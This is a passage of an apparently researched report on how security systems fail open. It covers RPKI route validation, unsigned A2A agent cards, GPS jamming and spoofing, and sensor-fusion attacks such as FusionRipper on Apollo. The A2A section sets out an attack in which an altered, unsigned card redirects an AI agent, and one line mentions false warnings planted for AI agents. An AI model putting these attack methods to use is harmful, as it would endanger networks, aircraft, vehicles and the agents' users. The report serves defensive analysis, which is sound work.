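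A network that uses RPKI runs a program called a validator, which downloads the records from public repositories and sorts route announcements into three classes. An announcement is valid if it matches a record, invalid if it contradicts one, and unknown if no usable record covers the addresses. Networks that enforce the check reject invalid routes but accept unknown ones. *Stalloris* (Hlavacek, Jeitner and colleagues, 2022) found that only 34.2% of assigned IPv4 addresses had a signed record, so rejecting unknown routes would have cut off the other two thirds.

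Suppose an attacker announces a bank's address block. While the validator holds the bank's record, the announcement is invalid and networks drop it. If the record disappears from the validator, the same announcement is classed as unknown, and networks may accept it even though the attacker hasn't forged anything.

An attacker who wants to make the record disappear has to wait, because validators keep copies. The records have a median validity of 545 days, but each repository also signs a manifest, a list of its current contents, which expires much sooner. Of 28,330 manifests that Hlavacek and colleagues collected in July 2021, 53% were valid for 24 hours or less. When a manifest expires, validators fail closed and discard everything it lists. This rule is meant to stop attackers from replaying old records, and it would be safe if routers also failed closed. But routers fail open when the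 validator leaves them with no data.

The attacker therefore has to keep the validator away from one repository until the manifest expires. Flooding the connection would work but would be conspicuous. The researchers used the repository's own defences instead. Many servers stop answering a client that sends too many requests, so the attacker sends requests with the validator's address forged as the sender, and the server starts ignoring the real validator. If the server answers *L* requests per second and the attacker sends *R*, the chance of blocking *n* connection attempts in a row is

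*p* = (1 − *L* / (1 + *R*))<sup>*n*</sup>

Routinator, a common validator, refreshes every ten minutes, or 144 times a day. With six tries per refresh, *n* is 864 tries a day. For a 50% chance of success against a server that answers 60 requests a second, the attacker has to send about 75,000 requests a second around each refresh.

The Stalloris technique reduces *n*. The attacker sets up a legitimate repository, which every validator will visit, and has it point to a chain of other repositories. Each one replies as slowly as the validator allows. Routinator waited up to 300 seconds at each of 32 levels, so a single refresh could take more than two and a half hours. That cuts *n* to 55 and the required rate to 4,800 requests a second. Stalloris is not enough on its own, because the attacker still has to block the target repository at least once.

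Hlavacek and colleagues found that 47% of repositories were vulnerable to the rate-limit method. Those repositories covered about 60% of the protected addresses, but the attack was highly practical against only about 3%, where the limits were very low. The researchers ran the attack against their own network and repository, which showed that it works but not that anyone has used it.

Capping the length of the chain stops the stalling but not the rate-limit attack. The researchers mainly recommended hosting repositories on more robust platforms, and progress on that seems partial. *A first look at common RPKI publication practices* (2025) counted 95 repositories besides those of the five regional registries, and found only a few practices that most operators follow. *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026) still calls each unavailable repository a single point of failure for everything beneath it,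 although the small number of independent repositories limits the damage for now.

An attacker may also be able to disable the validator. *Batch Me If You Can* (2026) reports 21 new flaws in validation software that let an attacker manipulate or switch off the check with only a malicious file in a properly registered repository. Developers have fixed all of them except those in OctoRPKI, which is no longer maintained.

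### The case for carrying on, and the reply

The argument for accepting a missing answer is that harmless failures far outnumber attacks. Suppose a check fails harmlessly once in 100 connections and an attack occurs once in a million (both figures are invented). A system that refuses to continue when the check fails will turn away about 10,000 legitimate connections for every attack it stops. Users will switch the check off or move to a product without it, leaving them unprotected.

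Strictness can also help an attacker. Hlavacek and colleagues warn that if networks treated missing route records as invalid, blocking one repository would disconnect them from every address block it covers. An attacker could then take many networks offline instead of only hijacking one victim's traffic.

The counterargument is that a security check exists for the rare connection under attack, where the attacker decides whether an answer arrives, so the number of harmless failures is the wrong measure. Accepting a missing answer leaves users with the overhead and delay of a check that an attacker who controls the network can disable. The check still helps against weaker attackers. For example, someone who can redirect traffic for one website but cannot interfere with the visitor's other connections cannot block a query to the certificate authority.

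I think systems should refuse to proceed without proof wherever engineers can make it rare for proof to be missing for harmless reasons, because refusing then does less damage. CRLite did this for certificate revocation by moving the lookup onto the user's computer. Email systems can refuse because a delayed message usually does little harm. Routing is the hardest of these cases, since most of the harm from a wrong refusal falls on networks that have done nothing wrong, and repositories have to improve before routers become stricter.

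### Optional signatures on agent descriptions

AI agents from different companies have begun to use shared protocols to find each other and hand over tasks. In one such protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its name, skills, network address and login requirements. Other agents read the card before deciding whether to send that agent work. The publisher can sign the card, but the protocol doesn't require it.

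An optional signature creates the same three outcomes. It can be valid, invalid or missing, and a missing signature is treated as normal. Suppose the accounts agent asks a supplier's agent to confirm an invoice. An attacker who can alter the supplier agent's card, perhaps by compromising a directory that stores it, could replace the network address and delete the signature. If the accounts agent accepts unsigned cards, it has no reason to reject the altered one. Cards normally travel over encrypted connections, so intercepting network traffic would not normally be enough to carry out this attack.

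Two security analyses from 2026 cover closely related problems but do not demonstrate this attack. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) compares several agent protocols against 11 security principles, one of which is that a protocol should default to its most restrictive behaviour after an error or in an ambiguous state. It notes that A2A card signing is optional, and that none of the four protocols in its layer-by-layer comparison cryptographically binds an agent to its list of capabilities. It does not show an attacker removing a signature, and Zheng and Zhang are withholding their findings on real software until developers have had time to respond.

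In Zheng and Zhang's formal models of linked protocols, an operation that needs the user's consent under one protocol can go through another that has no consent step. This is the closest their work comes to a downgrade. The result is about models, and the full evidence is not yet public.

Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *A2ABREAK*, modelled the A2A specification with 37 states and 76 transitions and found 11 vulnerabilities. They assumed that every party follows every rule and enables every optional safeguard, including card signing. This assumption strengthens the findings, because careless configuration can't explain them, but it also excludes the missing-signature attack from the analysis.

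They found that a signature confirms who published a card, but not whether the agent has the skills it advertises. They also list a gap in how a client decides which signing keys to trust, and say clients must not rely on a key location supplied by the card. An attacker who can choose the key can give a false card a valid signature without deleting anything.

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) lists missing rollback protection as a weakness that could let attackers push agents back to vulnerable protocol versions. Anbiaee and colleagues base this judgement on the protocols' designs. Their experiment measures how often a client runs a tool from the wrong provider, which is a different problem.

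The missing-signature attack on agent cards is therefore plausible, but these studies don't demonstrate it. The possible repairs resemble those for email. A client could record which agents have signed their cards before, but this gives no protection on first contact. It could instead consult a trusted directory of agents that sign, but someone has to secure the directory and keep it online. The protocol could also require signatures. That would be easier now than after thousands of companies have published unsigned cards, when rejecting them would break working services.

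## How jamming prepares a satellite receiver for false signals

A satellite navigation receiver sends nothing to the satellites, so there is no handshake for an attacker to tamper with. Each satellite in a system such as the American GPS or the European Galileo broadcasts the time and details of its orbit, and the receiver works out its position from how long the signals took to arrive. Most civilian signals carry no signature, so an attacker with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. A receiver that is already following the genuine signals tends not to pick up imitations unless the attacker times them very precisely, but jamming removes the need for that precision.

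### Searching for a signal and following it

Psiaki and Humphreys, in *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, a survey from 2016, describe the signal from each satellite as a product of four parts:

signal = *A* × *D*(*t* − *τ*) × *C*(*t* − *τ*) × carrier wave

*A* is the signal's strength, *D* is a slow stream of data about the satellite's orbit and clock, *C* is a spreading code, and *τ* is the signal's travel time. The spreading code is a fast sequence of pulses that resembles noise. Each satellite has its own code, and the civilian codes are public.

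The signal is very faint when it reaches the ground. To find it, the receiver generates its own copy of the code and shifts the copy in time until it lines up with the incoming one, which produces a peak. The shift gives *τ*. The satellite's motion also changes the signal's frequency, so the receiver must also search across frequencies. Engineers call this search acquisition.

Multiplying *τ* by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite, so an error of one microsecond in *τ* changes the result by about 300 metres. The receiver's clock is not that accurate, so the receiver has to solve for its clock error as well as its three coordinates. Solving for these four unknowns takes four satellites, and a fifth lets the receiver check whether the measurements agree.

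Once the receiver has found a signal, it stops searching and starts tracking. It checks whether the signal is slightly ahead of or behind its own copy of the code, and adjusts the copy to keep the peak centred. On the basic civilian GPS signal, it checks a window of only a microsecond or two, in a code that repeats every millisecond. A false signal that arrives outside the window, or at the wrong frequency, adds a little noise but doesn't move the peak. Engineers designed tracking to follow faint signals efficiently, and its resistance to false ones is a side effect.

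### Breaking the lock or taking it over

Psiaki and Humphreys describe two main ways to make a receiver follow false signals. In the first, the attacker jams the receiver until it loses the genuine signals and has to search again. The attacker then broadcasts false signals much stronger than the genuine ones, which are still present. Because the receiver no longer has a narrow tracking window to protect it, it is very likely to lock onto the false signals.

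The other method avoids the interruption because the receiver never loses lock. The attacker starts with a very weak false signal that has the same delay and frequency as the genuine one, so the two peaks coincide. The attacker then slowly raises the power until the receiver is following the false peak, and moves that peak away from the real one. By coordinating this across every satellite's signal, the attacker can make the receiver calculate a false position. The fifth-satellite check doesn't detect this, because the false measurements agree with each other.

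Gradual takeover is harder to detect but also much harder to carry out. The attacker must receive the genuine signals and know where the victim's antenna is, so that the false signals arrive there with the same delays as the genuine ones. Psiaki and Humphreys knew of only two groups that had built and tested a device that could do this. In one experiment, researchers used spoofing to steer a yacht off course. By contrast, free software published in 2015 could generate false GPS signals, and the equipment to transmit them cost less than $5,000.

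Jamming followed by spoofing has the same two steps as the *d* × *w* attack in the first section. However, the receiver returns to the same radio band instead of switching to another source, and it is easier to deceive when it returns.

A receiver could detect a false signal by comparing its new position with the last good one. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency uses a similar test on the positions that aircraft broadcast, where a jump that would require a physically impossible speed may indicate spoofing (EASA, 2026). But this test gets weaker as the jamming goes on. An airliner flying at 900 km/h covers 15 km in a minute, so after ten minutes without a signal, a false position 150 km from the last good one is still physically possible.

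Jamming also gives a warning, because the receiver reports that it has lost the signal, but this doesn't show whether false signals will follow. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a safety bulletin issued in July, points out that no cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Crews usually notice jamming at once because systems stop working. Spoofing may take longer to recognise, and EASA considers it the greater safety risk.

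### Galileo's delayed keys

Galileo now lets receivers authenticate the data in its signals through a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). Ordinary digital signatures are long and the satellites send data slowly, so OSNMA mostly uses short authentication tags. Computing a tag requires a secret key. If every receiver held that key, anyone could extract it from one receiver and forge tags for the others, so Galileo publishes each key only after the satellites have finished using it.

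The operators first create a chain of keys with a one-way function *H*, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse:

*K*<sub>*n*−1</sub> = *H*(*K*<sub>*n*</sub>)

The system's operators use a one-way function *H* to compute the chain of keys from last to first, and the satellites release the keys in the opposite order. A satellite broadcasts its orbit data with a tag made from a key that nobody outside the system has seen, and the receiver stores both the data and the tag. The satellite broadcasts the key later, typically after about half a minute. The receiver applies *H* to confirm that the key belongs to the chain, whose starting point carries an ordinary digital signature, and then checks the tag. An attacker can use the published key to make a valid tag, but the receiver accepts only tags that arrived before the key's release.

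The receiver needs the approximate time from a source other than satellite signals. If an attacker can set its clock back, the receiver will treat keys that are already public as still secret and accept forged tags. An ordinary clock is accurate enough, as long as satellite signals cannot reset it.

The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* explains that a successful OSNMA check shows that the navigation data came from Galileo and nobody has altered them. But a receiver calculates its position from both the data and the signals' arrival times, and OSNMA doesn't authenticate the arrival times. Psiaki and Humphreys describe an attack called meaconing, in which the attacker records genuine signals and rebroadcasts them at higher power. The data and tags remain valid, but the receiver calculates the position of the attacker's antenna and a time that is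 slightly too early. Meaconing can work even against encrypted military signals.

The simplest version of this attack can produce only one false position, that of the recording antenna. An attacker with several antennas can choose another position by delaying each satellite's signal by a different amount. If only the slow data stream is unpredictable, the attacker can also estimate each bit as it arrives and insert it into an artificial signal. Attackers need these methods because of OSNMA, whereas a cheap signal generator would once have been enough. *Galileo to be the first GNSS to offer authentication service worldwide*, an announcement by the EU's space agency (EUSPA), says that OSNMA doesn't prevent spoofing or jamming but makes spoofing significantly harder.

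OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025, after a public test phase that began in November 2021. According to the trade publication Inside GNSS (2026), the focus has since moved to getting receivers to use it. The Galileo Signal Authentication Service, which will authenticate the ranging signal as well as the data, is still in preparation. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) also announces plans to authenticate the data that GPS satellites broadcast.

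Until then, a receiver that uses both systems needs a rule for when Galileo's authentication is missing, just as a browser needs one for when it checks whether a certificate has been revoked and gets no reply. If the receiver keeps using unauthenticated GPS signals, an attacker can jam Galileo and spoof GPS. If it requires authentication, jamming Galileo leaves it without a position. It could also label the GPS position as unverified, but that helps only if the equipment that receives the position treats unverified positions differently.

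### How often aircraft lose GPS

Aircraft now encounter interference so often that losing the signal is weak evidence of an attack on a particular flight. *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026), a presentation by a Boeing engineer, covers 886 Boeing 777s and 787s that automatically recorded GPS problems. These aircraft made 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025 and recorded problems on 90,532 of them, or about 30%. The rate was highest, at 77%, in the airspace around Ankara. The aircraft are mostly long-haul and many of their routes pass near conflict zones, so the average for all airliners is probably lower.

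Of the flights with symptoms, Murphy classes 72% as having lost GPS, 19% as having position errors and 9% as having date or time errors. Overall, 92% recovered before landing and about 7,200 did not. Aircraft recovered from 94% of signal losses but only 77% of date and time errors. The recorders noted symptoms, not causes, so the figures don't show how often someone used jamming to prepare for spoofing. Many of the affected aircraft were probably not the intended targets, since much of this interference is aimed at military aircraft and drones.

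The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which represents airlines, has a larger dataset. Its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) counts about 1.5 million losses of GPS in 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. The rate doubled from 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then barely rose, to a provisional 57.1 in 2025. The number of losses rose faster, by 220% between 2021 and 2024 according to AviationPros' *EASA and IATA Publish Comprehensive Plan to Mitigate Risks of GNSS Interference*, which suggests that part of that increase in number came from IATA recording more flights.

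Spoofing seems to be growing faster than jamming. Announcing its annual safety report, IATA (2026) says reports of jamming rose 67% from 2023 to 2025, while reports of spoofing rose 193%. But these figures depend on what airlines choose to report. EASA asks airlines to report all spoofing but tells them they need not report jamming that had no effect on safety, so the comparison may understate the growth of jamming.

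The total number of spoofing incidents is even less certain. RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026) summarises an Aviation Week article reporting that EASA counted about 6,000 incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach to an airport, and that the true number may be 50 times higher. The foundation campaigns for alternatives to GPS, and its summary gives no method for the higher estimate.

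Ships face the same problem. *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns* (Gaur, 2026) reports that the Middle East crisis of early 2026 brought the highest concentration of maritime jamming on record, and that interference near the Strait of Hormuz increased the risk of collisions.

### Landing without satellites

An airliner can navigate without satellites in several ways. Its inertial system measures acceleration and rotation to calculate how far the aircraft has moved from a known starting point. Ground stations provide distances and bearings by radio, and the instrument landing system (ILS) guides aircraft down to a runway. Air traffic controllers who can see the aircraft on radar can also tell the crew which heading to fly.

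The inertial system is a form of holdover. It receives no outside signal, so nobody can jam it, but its errors accumulate, typically by a mile or two every hour. Murphy therefore recommends it only for short outages and wants airports and airlines to keep using ground-based aids for longer ones. Those aids don't depend on satellites, but they also rely on radio signals, and Murphy marks them as potential targets for attack.

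The fallback worked on 9 November 2026, when seven aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol airport reported problems with satellite navigation and interference disrupted the satellite-based approach procedure. All seven landed safely with help from controllers. UA.News' *GPS interference over the Netherlands affected about 80 aircraft* (2026), which relays other outlets' reports, quotes the Belgian air traffic service as saying that aircraft can use the instrument landing system (ILS) when they cannot fly a satellite-based approach.

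The extent and cause of the incident are less clear. UA.News reports about 80 affected aircraft, based on tracking data, while IO+'s *GPS disruption affects dozens of aircraft over the Netherlands* (2026) cites another tracking service that counted about 50. The tracking data also showed interference over Belgium, but the Belgian service said it had received no reports that day. Dutch air traffic control thought deliberate jamming was the likely cause. One analysis placed a possible transmitter at sea level, 150 to 200 km north of the island of Texel. Six Russian-flagged ships were in the wider area, but nobody has established that any of them was responsible.

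A small King Air aircraft had a fatal crash on approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, on 14 May 2026. *GNSS Interference a Growing Threat in the U.S* (2026), by the pilot training company FlightSafety, quotes US investigators as saying that the military was jamming GPS in the area at the time. Their preliminary report doesn't establish whether the jamming contributed.

The Dutch approaches had a good alternative because Schiphol has ILS. For airports that offer only satellite-based approaches, EASA asks national authorities to make sure that crews can easily find a suitable alternative airport. It also wants countries to keep their ground stations running. Closing stations that aircraft rarely need saves money but leaves crews with fewer options when jamming starts.

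### Backups that already contain the false position

The inertial system is an independent backup only if the false signals haven't already affected it. Many modern aircraft use satellite positions to correct the inertial system's gradual drift, and this correction can introduce a false position. The combined system may treat the difference between the satellite and inertial positions as an inertial error and replace a correct position with a wrong one. The next section covers how such systems determine which sensor to use.

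techntrek (2026), a technology blog, quotes a guide from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which warns that spoofing may have "lingering effects" on an aircraft's inertial position and system clock. EASA likewise lists deviations in combined inertial and satellite positions among the symptoms of spoofing. A crew that switches off satellite navigation may therefore go on following a false position that the inertial system has stored.

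An aircraft that loses GPS completely may have a better backup than one whose GPS still appears to work but is being gradually spoofed. When jamming comes first, it stops the satellite corrections, and the backup inertial system drifts from its last good position. Gradual spoofing before any jamming corrupts the inertial system too, because the corrections continue and carry the error into it.

Other backups can share the same weakness. Many aircraft broadcast their satellite position to controllers, so a controller who relies on those broadcasts sees the same false position as the crew. EASA advises controllers to guide aircraft only where they have radar or another independent source. Murphy notes that many aircraft functions use the satellite time and date without checking them against another source. A false date can cause the aircraft to discard text messages from controllers, so the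 crew loses one way of asking for help.

EASA advises airlines to make sure that the backups to satellite navigation work before an aircraft enters an affected area. If other equipment is broken, whatever is used in its place should not depend on satellites. The only exception is a repair flight. Crews should also check their position against ground-based navigation aids and satellite time against another clock.

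The problem can continue after an aircraft leaves the affected area. In a sample of about 370,000 flights, IATA found that receivers exposed to interference often took more than 30 minutes to recover. EASA warns that false positions can appear later in a flight, including during approach, and that some aircraft cannot use satellite navigation again before landing.

### Warnings that crews stop believing

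A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and sounds a "PULL UP" alarm if a collision seems close. When spoofing moves the aircraft's apparent position to a mountainside, the alarm can sound while the aircraft is cruising safely. According to EASA, some crews responded by climbing steeply without coordinating with controllers. This is dangerous in busy airspace, particularly because terrain warnings take priority over traffic warnings on the aircraft. The harm comes from obeying a safety alert, as with the false compliance warnings that Xiao planted for AI agents.

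Ignoring the alarm can be worse. In 2024 findings hosted by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, a workgroup on GPS spoofing named the degraded terrain warning system as its greatest safety concern. The group reported that the system doesn't work correctly after spoofing, even once GPS has returned. It called the number of false alerts "astounding" and described an "increasing normalization of risk". The FAA guide lists similar effects on pilots, including mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts, according to the summary in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026).

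Pilots can usually switch off the part of the system that uses the stored map. Simpler warnings based on radio measurements of height above the ground still work, but they give less notice of a mountain ahead. Switching off the map makes sense in a high cruise over known terrain, where a collision with the ground is very unlikely. It is much riskier if the crew forgets to switch the map back on before descending, or if the false position returns during the approach. A crew that leaves the system on but stops trusting its warnings also loses much of that protection, and no cockpit indicator shows the loss.

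## How sensor fusion shifts trust to the sensor under attack

An airline crew that switches from satellite navigation to the instrument landing system makes that decision at a definite moment. Driverless cars and many drones often make no such decision, because their software continuously combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of position, a method called sensor fusion. If one sensor gets worse, the software gives it less weight and relies more on the others. An attacker who controls one of those other sensors therefore gains influence, even though the system never visibly falls back.

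### Weighting sensors by their expected error

Suppose several sensors measure the same position, and their errors are independent and average out to zero. The most accurate way to combine them is inverse-variance weighting:

weight of sensor *i* = (1/*σ*<sub>*i*</sub>²) / (1/*σ*<sub>1</sub>² + 1/*σ*<sub>2</sub>² + … + 1/*σ*<sub>*n*</sub>²)

Here *n* is the number of sensors, and *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> is the standard deviation of sensor *i*'s error, roughly the error's typical size. The variance is *σ*<sub>*i*</sub> squared. The weights add up to 1.

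If a trusted laser system has an error of 1 m and a GPS receiver has an error of 10 m, GPS gets a weight of 0.01/1.01, or about 1%. A spoofer who shifts the GPS position by 100 m then moves the combined estimate by about 1 m. If the laser's error rises to 50 m, because of heavy rain or because someone has interfered with it, the weight of GPS becomes 0.01/0.0104, or about 96%, and the same false signal moves the estimate by about 96 m.

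A moving vehicle can also use its previous position. The Kalman filter, the most common method of sensor fusion, predicts the vehicle's position from its last estimate and its motion, then corrects the prediction with the next measurement. For a single coordinate:

*K* = *P* / (*P* + *R*)

new estimate = *x* + *K*(*z* − *x*)

The predicted position *x* has error variance *P*, and the measured position *z* has error variance *R*. The Kalman gain *K*, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the measurement moves the estimate. It is the same inverse-variance weight, with the prediction treated as another sensor. Real filters track position, speed and orientation together, so *P*, *R* and *K* become matrices, but the principle is the same.

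Each measurement reduces *P* to (1 − *K*)*P*. Without measurements, the filter is in holdover, and *P* grows as the prediction becomes less reliable.

### A gate that widens during an outage

Most filters check whether a measurement is plausible before using it. A common rule, called a gate, accepts a measurement only if

|*z* − *x*| ≤ 3√(*P* + *R*)

The square root is the standard deviation that the filter calculates for the difference between measurement and prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, this three-sigma gate rejects about one genuine measurement in 370.

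With an uncertainty of 5 m in both the prediction and the measurement, the gate extends about 21 m on each side. If the prediction's uncertainty grows to 200 m during an outage, the gate extends about 600 m on each side. It has to widen because the prediction may be 200 m off by then, and a narrow gate would reject the genuine signal that could correct it.

Suppose an attacker supplies a false position 500 m away. The filter would have rejected it before the outage but now accepts it, and since *K* is above 0.999, the estimate moves almost the whole 500 m. The measurement also reduces the prediction's uncertainty to about 5 m, so the gate shrinks back to 21 m, centred on the false position. If the trusted sensor then recovers and reports the true position, the filter rejects it as implausible.

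### How FusionRipper took over Apollo's position estimate

In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) investigated whether GPS spoofing could exploit sensor fusion in Apollo, a self-driving system that the Chinese company Baidu was already using in robotaxis. Apollo's filter predicts the car's position from accelerometers and gyroscopes, which report 200 times a second. It corrects the prediction once a second with GPS and five times a second with a locator that matches scans from a laser sensor (LiDAR) to a stored map. Many researchers believed that this combination could defeat GPS spoofing, because GPS alone could not determine the position estimate.

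Sensor fusion usually limited the effect of false GPS positions. Researchers took a four-minute recording of a real drive and searched for the most damaging false positions in each ten-second window. A car has to deviate by about 0.9 m to leave a local road, and in 76% of the windows even the most damaging positions caused a smaller deviation. The first false position could shift the estimate by at most 6 cm because Apollo's outlier check rejected any that would have shifted it further, and the lidar corrected most of that shift before the next GPS reading. In a simulated drive without sensor noise, the deviation never exceeded 8 cm.

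But in 14% of the windows, the deviation grew exponentially and passed 2 m. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect. Each false GPS position moved the estimate further than the laser could correct, until the laser's position was so far from the estimate that the gate rejected the laser's data. GPS then dominated the estimate, even though the laser was still working.

The effect was most strongly associated with a high *P* at the start of the window and high uncertainty in the laser locator. Both came from ordinary sensor noise and errors in matching scans to the map. An attacker outside the car cannot see these conditions and has little control over them, so the researchers designed an attack, FusionRipper, in which the attacker waits for them to occur.

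The attacker follows the victim in another car and broadcasts GPS signals that put the victim a constant distance to one side of its true position. If the victim drifts about 30 cm from the centre of its lane, enough to touch a lane line on a local road, its filter is probably in a vulnerable period. The attacker then increases the false offset with every GPS update:

offset = *δ* × *f*<sup>*i*</sup>

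Here *δ* is the initial offset, *f* is a growth factor and *i* counts the updates. With an initial offset of 0.6 m and a growth factor of 1.5, the false position is almost 7 m off after six seconds. The car steers to cancel the apparent error, so it moves left if its estimated position moves right.

Shen and colleagues tested FusionRipper on six recorded drives. With two minutes to attack and the best settings for each drive, it pushed the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in at least 91.3%. The attack took less than 35 seconds on average. On Apollo's own recording, the full attack succeeded in 98% of off-road attempts, compared with only 10% when the attacker skipped the waiting stage and increased the offset from the start.

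These success rates are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best of 180 combinations of *δ* and *f* after trying them all on the same drive. When they chose the settings on other drives by the same car, success averaged 84.2% for off-road attacks and 80.7% for wrong-way attacks. These rates are still high, and probably closer to what a real attacker could expect.

The researchers tested FusionRipper on recordings and in a simulator, without attacking a real car or broadcasting false signals. In the published simulator demonstrations, the car drives at 1 m/s. Apollo's filter was the only production-grade one they could obtain. FusionRipper succeeded every time against two other filters, but these were so unstable that even random false positions usually worked, so the results provide little evidence about commercial cars. Shen and colleagues' *FusionRipper* website says it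 is unclear whether other companies' cars are vulnerable, and that the attack does not apply to Tesla's Autopilot, which did not locate the car in this way.

### What has changed since 2020

FusionRipper is now out of date as a product test. Apollo's latest release was version 5.5 when the study came out, and it has since reached at least version 10.0. Shen (2021), in an article also titled *Drift with Devil*, reported that the team had told 29 companies about the problem, of which 17 were investigating it and one was working on a fix.

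The weakness seems to have outlasted those versions. *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that Apollo used the same fusion module from version 2.0 to version 10.0. Baidu distributes the module without source code, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it changed in between. Zhang and colleagues informed the developers before publishing their own attack, but do not mention a fix.

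Zhang and colleagues' attack depends less on luck than FusionRipper. Shen and colleagues had found no significant link between the car's motion and the take-over effect, but Zhang and colleagues found in simulations that the filter's gain for GPS rises as the car accelerates, and that false positions cause larger deviations at higher speeds. An attacker can therefore wait until the car pulls away from a standstill, or brake sharply in front of it so that it has to stop and pull away again. By braking, the attacker creates the vulnerable period, as in the other attacks in this report.

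The researchers compared the two attacks on a recorded Apollo drive, with large errors added to the spoofing. Their newer attack succeeded in 82% of off-road attempts and 73.5% of wrong-way attempts, compared with 59.5% and 45.5% for FusionRipper. The comparison favours the newer attack because it started only while the car was accelerating or cruising, whereas FusionRipper started at random points. The result suggests that FusionRipper's original success rates depended on precise spoofing.

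Zhang and colleagues also made a real vehicle running Apollo 6.0 hit a kerb on a closed road. They fed the false positions directly into its software instead of broadcasting them, and the vehicle could not exceed 4.5 m/s. The test covered the vehicle's steering and planning as well as its filter, but did not show that an attacker can deceive a moving car's receiver by radio with the necessary precision.

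Other researchers have attacked the laser, which was the trusted sensor in *FusionRipper*. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2025) used false laser pulses to cause position errors of at least 4.2 m, more than the width of a typical lane, in experiments with real vehicles. *DisorientLiDAR* (Lao, Zhang et al., 2025) identified the features of a scene that a laser locator depends on most, so that an attacker could remove them. An attacker might be able to degrade the laser this way first, then spoof GPS and exploit the extra weight that sensor fusion gives it.

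Relying more on the laser would only shift the vulnerability from GPS to the laser. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on driverless cars, traces how an error in one sensor leads to a crash. For several laser attacks, the error spreads only if the laser dominates the fusion, just as GPS had to dominate in FusionRipper.

### Capping a sensor's influence

The most direct defence is to limit how far any one sensor can move the estimate. If the Kalman gain were capped at 0.1, for example, the false position 500 m away would move the estimate by 50 m instead of almost 500 m, which leaves time for other sensors to correct it. If no other sensor is working, the cap only slows the attack. After ten updates with the same false position, the estimate has still moved 65% of the way towards it.

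The cap slows genuine corrections as much as false ones. If a car leaves a long tunnel with a position error of 200 m and the gain is 0.1, the filter needs 51 GPS updates, almost a minute at one per second, to reduce the error below 1 m. A fixed limit on the width of the gate is stricter, but if the prediction has drifted beyond that limit, the filter rejects every correct measurement and cannot recover on its own. The car then needs another way to confirm its position before it can safely accept a large correction.

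### Checking that sensors are independent

Inverse-variance weighting assumes independent errors. Suppose a laser locator and a GPS receiver each have an error of 10 m, so each gets half the weight. If a designer adds a third position source with the same error and a hidden dependence on the same GPS signal, the filter still treats it as independent. GPS now has two thirds of the weight, and its two copies appear to confirm each other. The aircraft inertial systems in the previous section cause this problem when their output has already been corrected with satellite positions.

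A designer can trace where each input comes from and treat related inputs as one. If the relationship is unknown, covariance intersection can combine estimates without assuming they are independent. For a single coordinate, it uses the more precise estimate and ignores the other. The method avoids false confidence but loses accuracy when the sources are independent.

An independent sensor outside the filter can also check its result. Shen and colleagues suggested using cameras to detect lane markings, since a car under attack leaves its lane even though its estimated position looks normal. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) turned this idea into a defence called LD3, which detects the attack and stops the car in its current lane. In tests on recorded drives, LD3 detected every attack of the most advanced kind then known, without false alarms. It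 also withstood two attacks designed to defeat it, including one that targeted its lane detection.

LD3 depends on visible lane markings, and worn lines or legitimate lane changes could cause false alarms. Detecting an attack does not restore the car's position estimate. Shen and colleagues point out that a car without a reliable position may be unable to find the hard shoulder, so it could stop in a motorway lane.

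### Testing for accumulated drift

A gate tests each measurement separately, so it can miss a small error that is always in the same direction. With the 21 m gate from the earlier example, a false position 5 m to the left of where independent sensors place the car passes every time. Averaging many measurements can reveal a deliberate offset like this, because random errors tend to cancel out and the offset remains. The three-sigma limit for the average of *n* independent differences is 21/√*n* metres, which falls to 5 m after 18 measurements.

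In *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems*, Lee, Cho and Min (2017) test the history of differences between measurements and predictions instead of only the latest difference. The test needs a reference that the attacker has not shifted. If the filter accepts the false positions, its predictions move towards them, so the differences that the test adds up get smaller.

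Waiting for more measurements also gives the attacker time. At one GPS update a second, 18 measurements take 18 seconds, longer than the 16.6 seconds Zhang and colleagues' off-road attack took on average. Using fewer measurements speeds up detection but causes more false alarms. An outdated map or a badly calibrated sensor can also cause a steady offset without an attack, so the software has to tolerate some offset, which an attacker can exploit.

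Attackers can also design false positions to pass these tests. *Anomaly Detection and Secure Position Estimation* (2025) describes an attack that evades the chi-squared test, a common form of the gate that Apollo also uses, and drives the car off the road. In *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection*, Jung and Yoon (2025) used an additional motion sensor outside the target system to estimate the vehicle's motion and adjusted the false GPS positions to match. A check against the vehicle's own accelerometers and gyroscopes therefore did not detect the false positions. That attack requires accurate, live information about the vehicle's motion, which is much harder to get than a transmitter.

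## Failsafe modes in drones and driverless cars

A failsafe is a fixed response that designers program for when a vehicle loses a channel it depends on. A drone may hover, land or fly back to its take-off point, and a driverless car may pull over. A failsafe interrupts the journey, whereas sensor fusion changes which source the vehicle relies on while it continues to the same destination.

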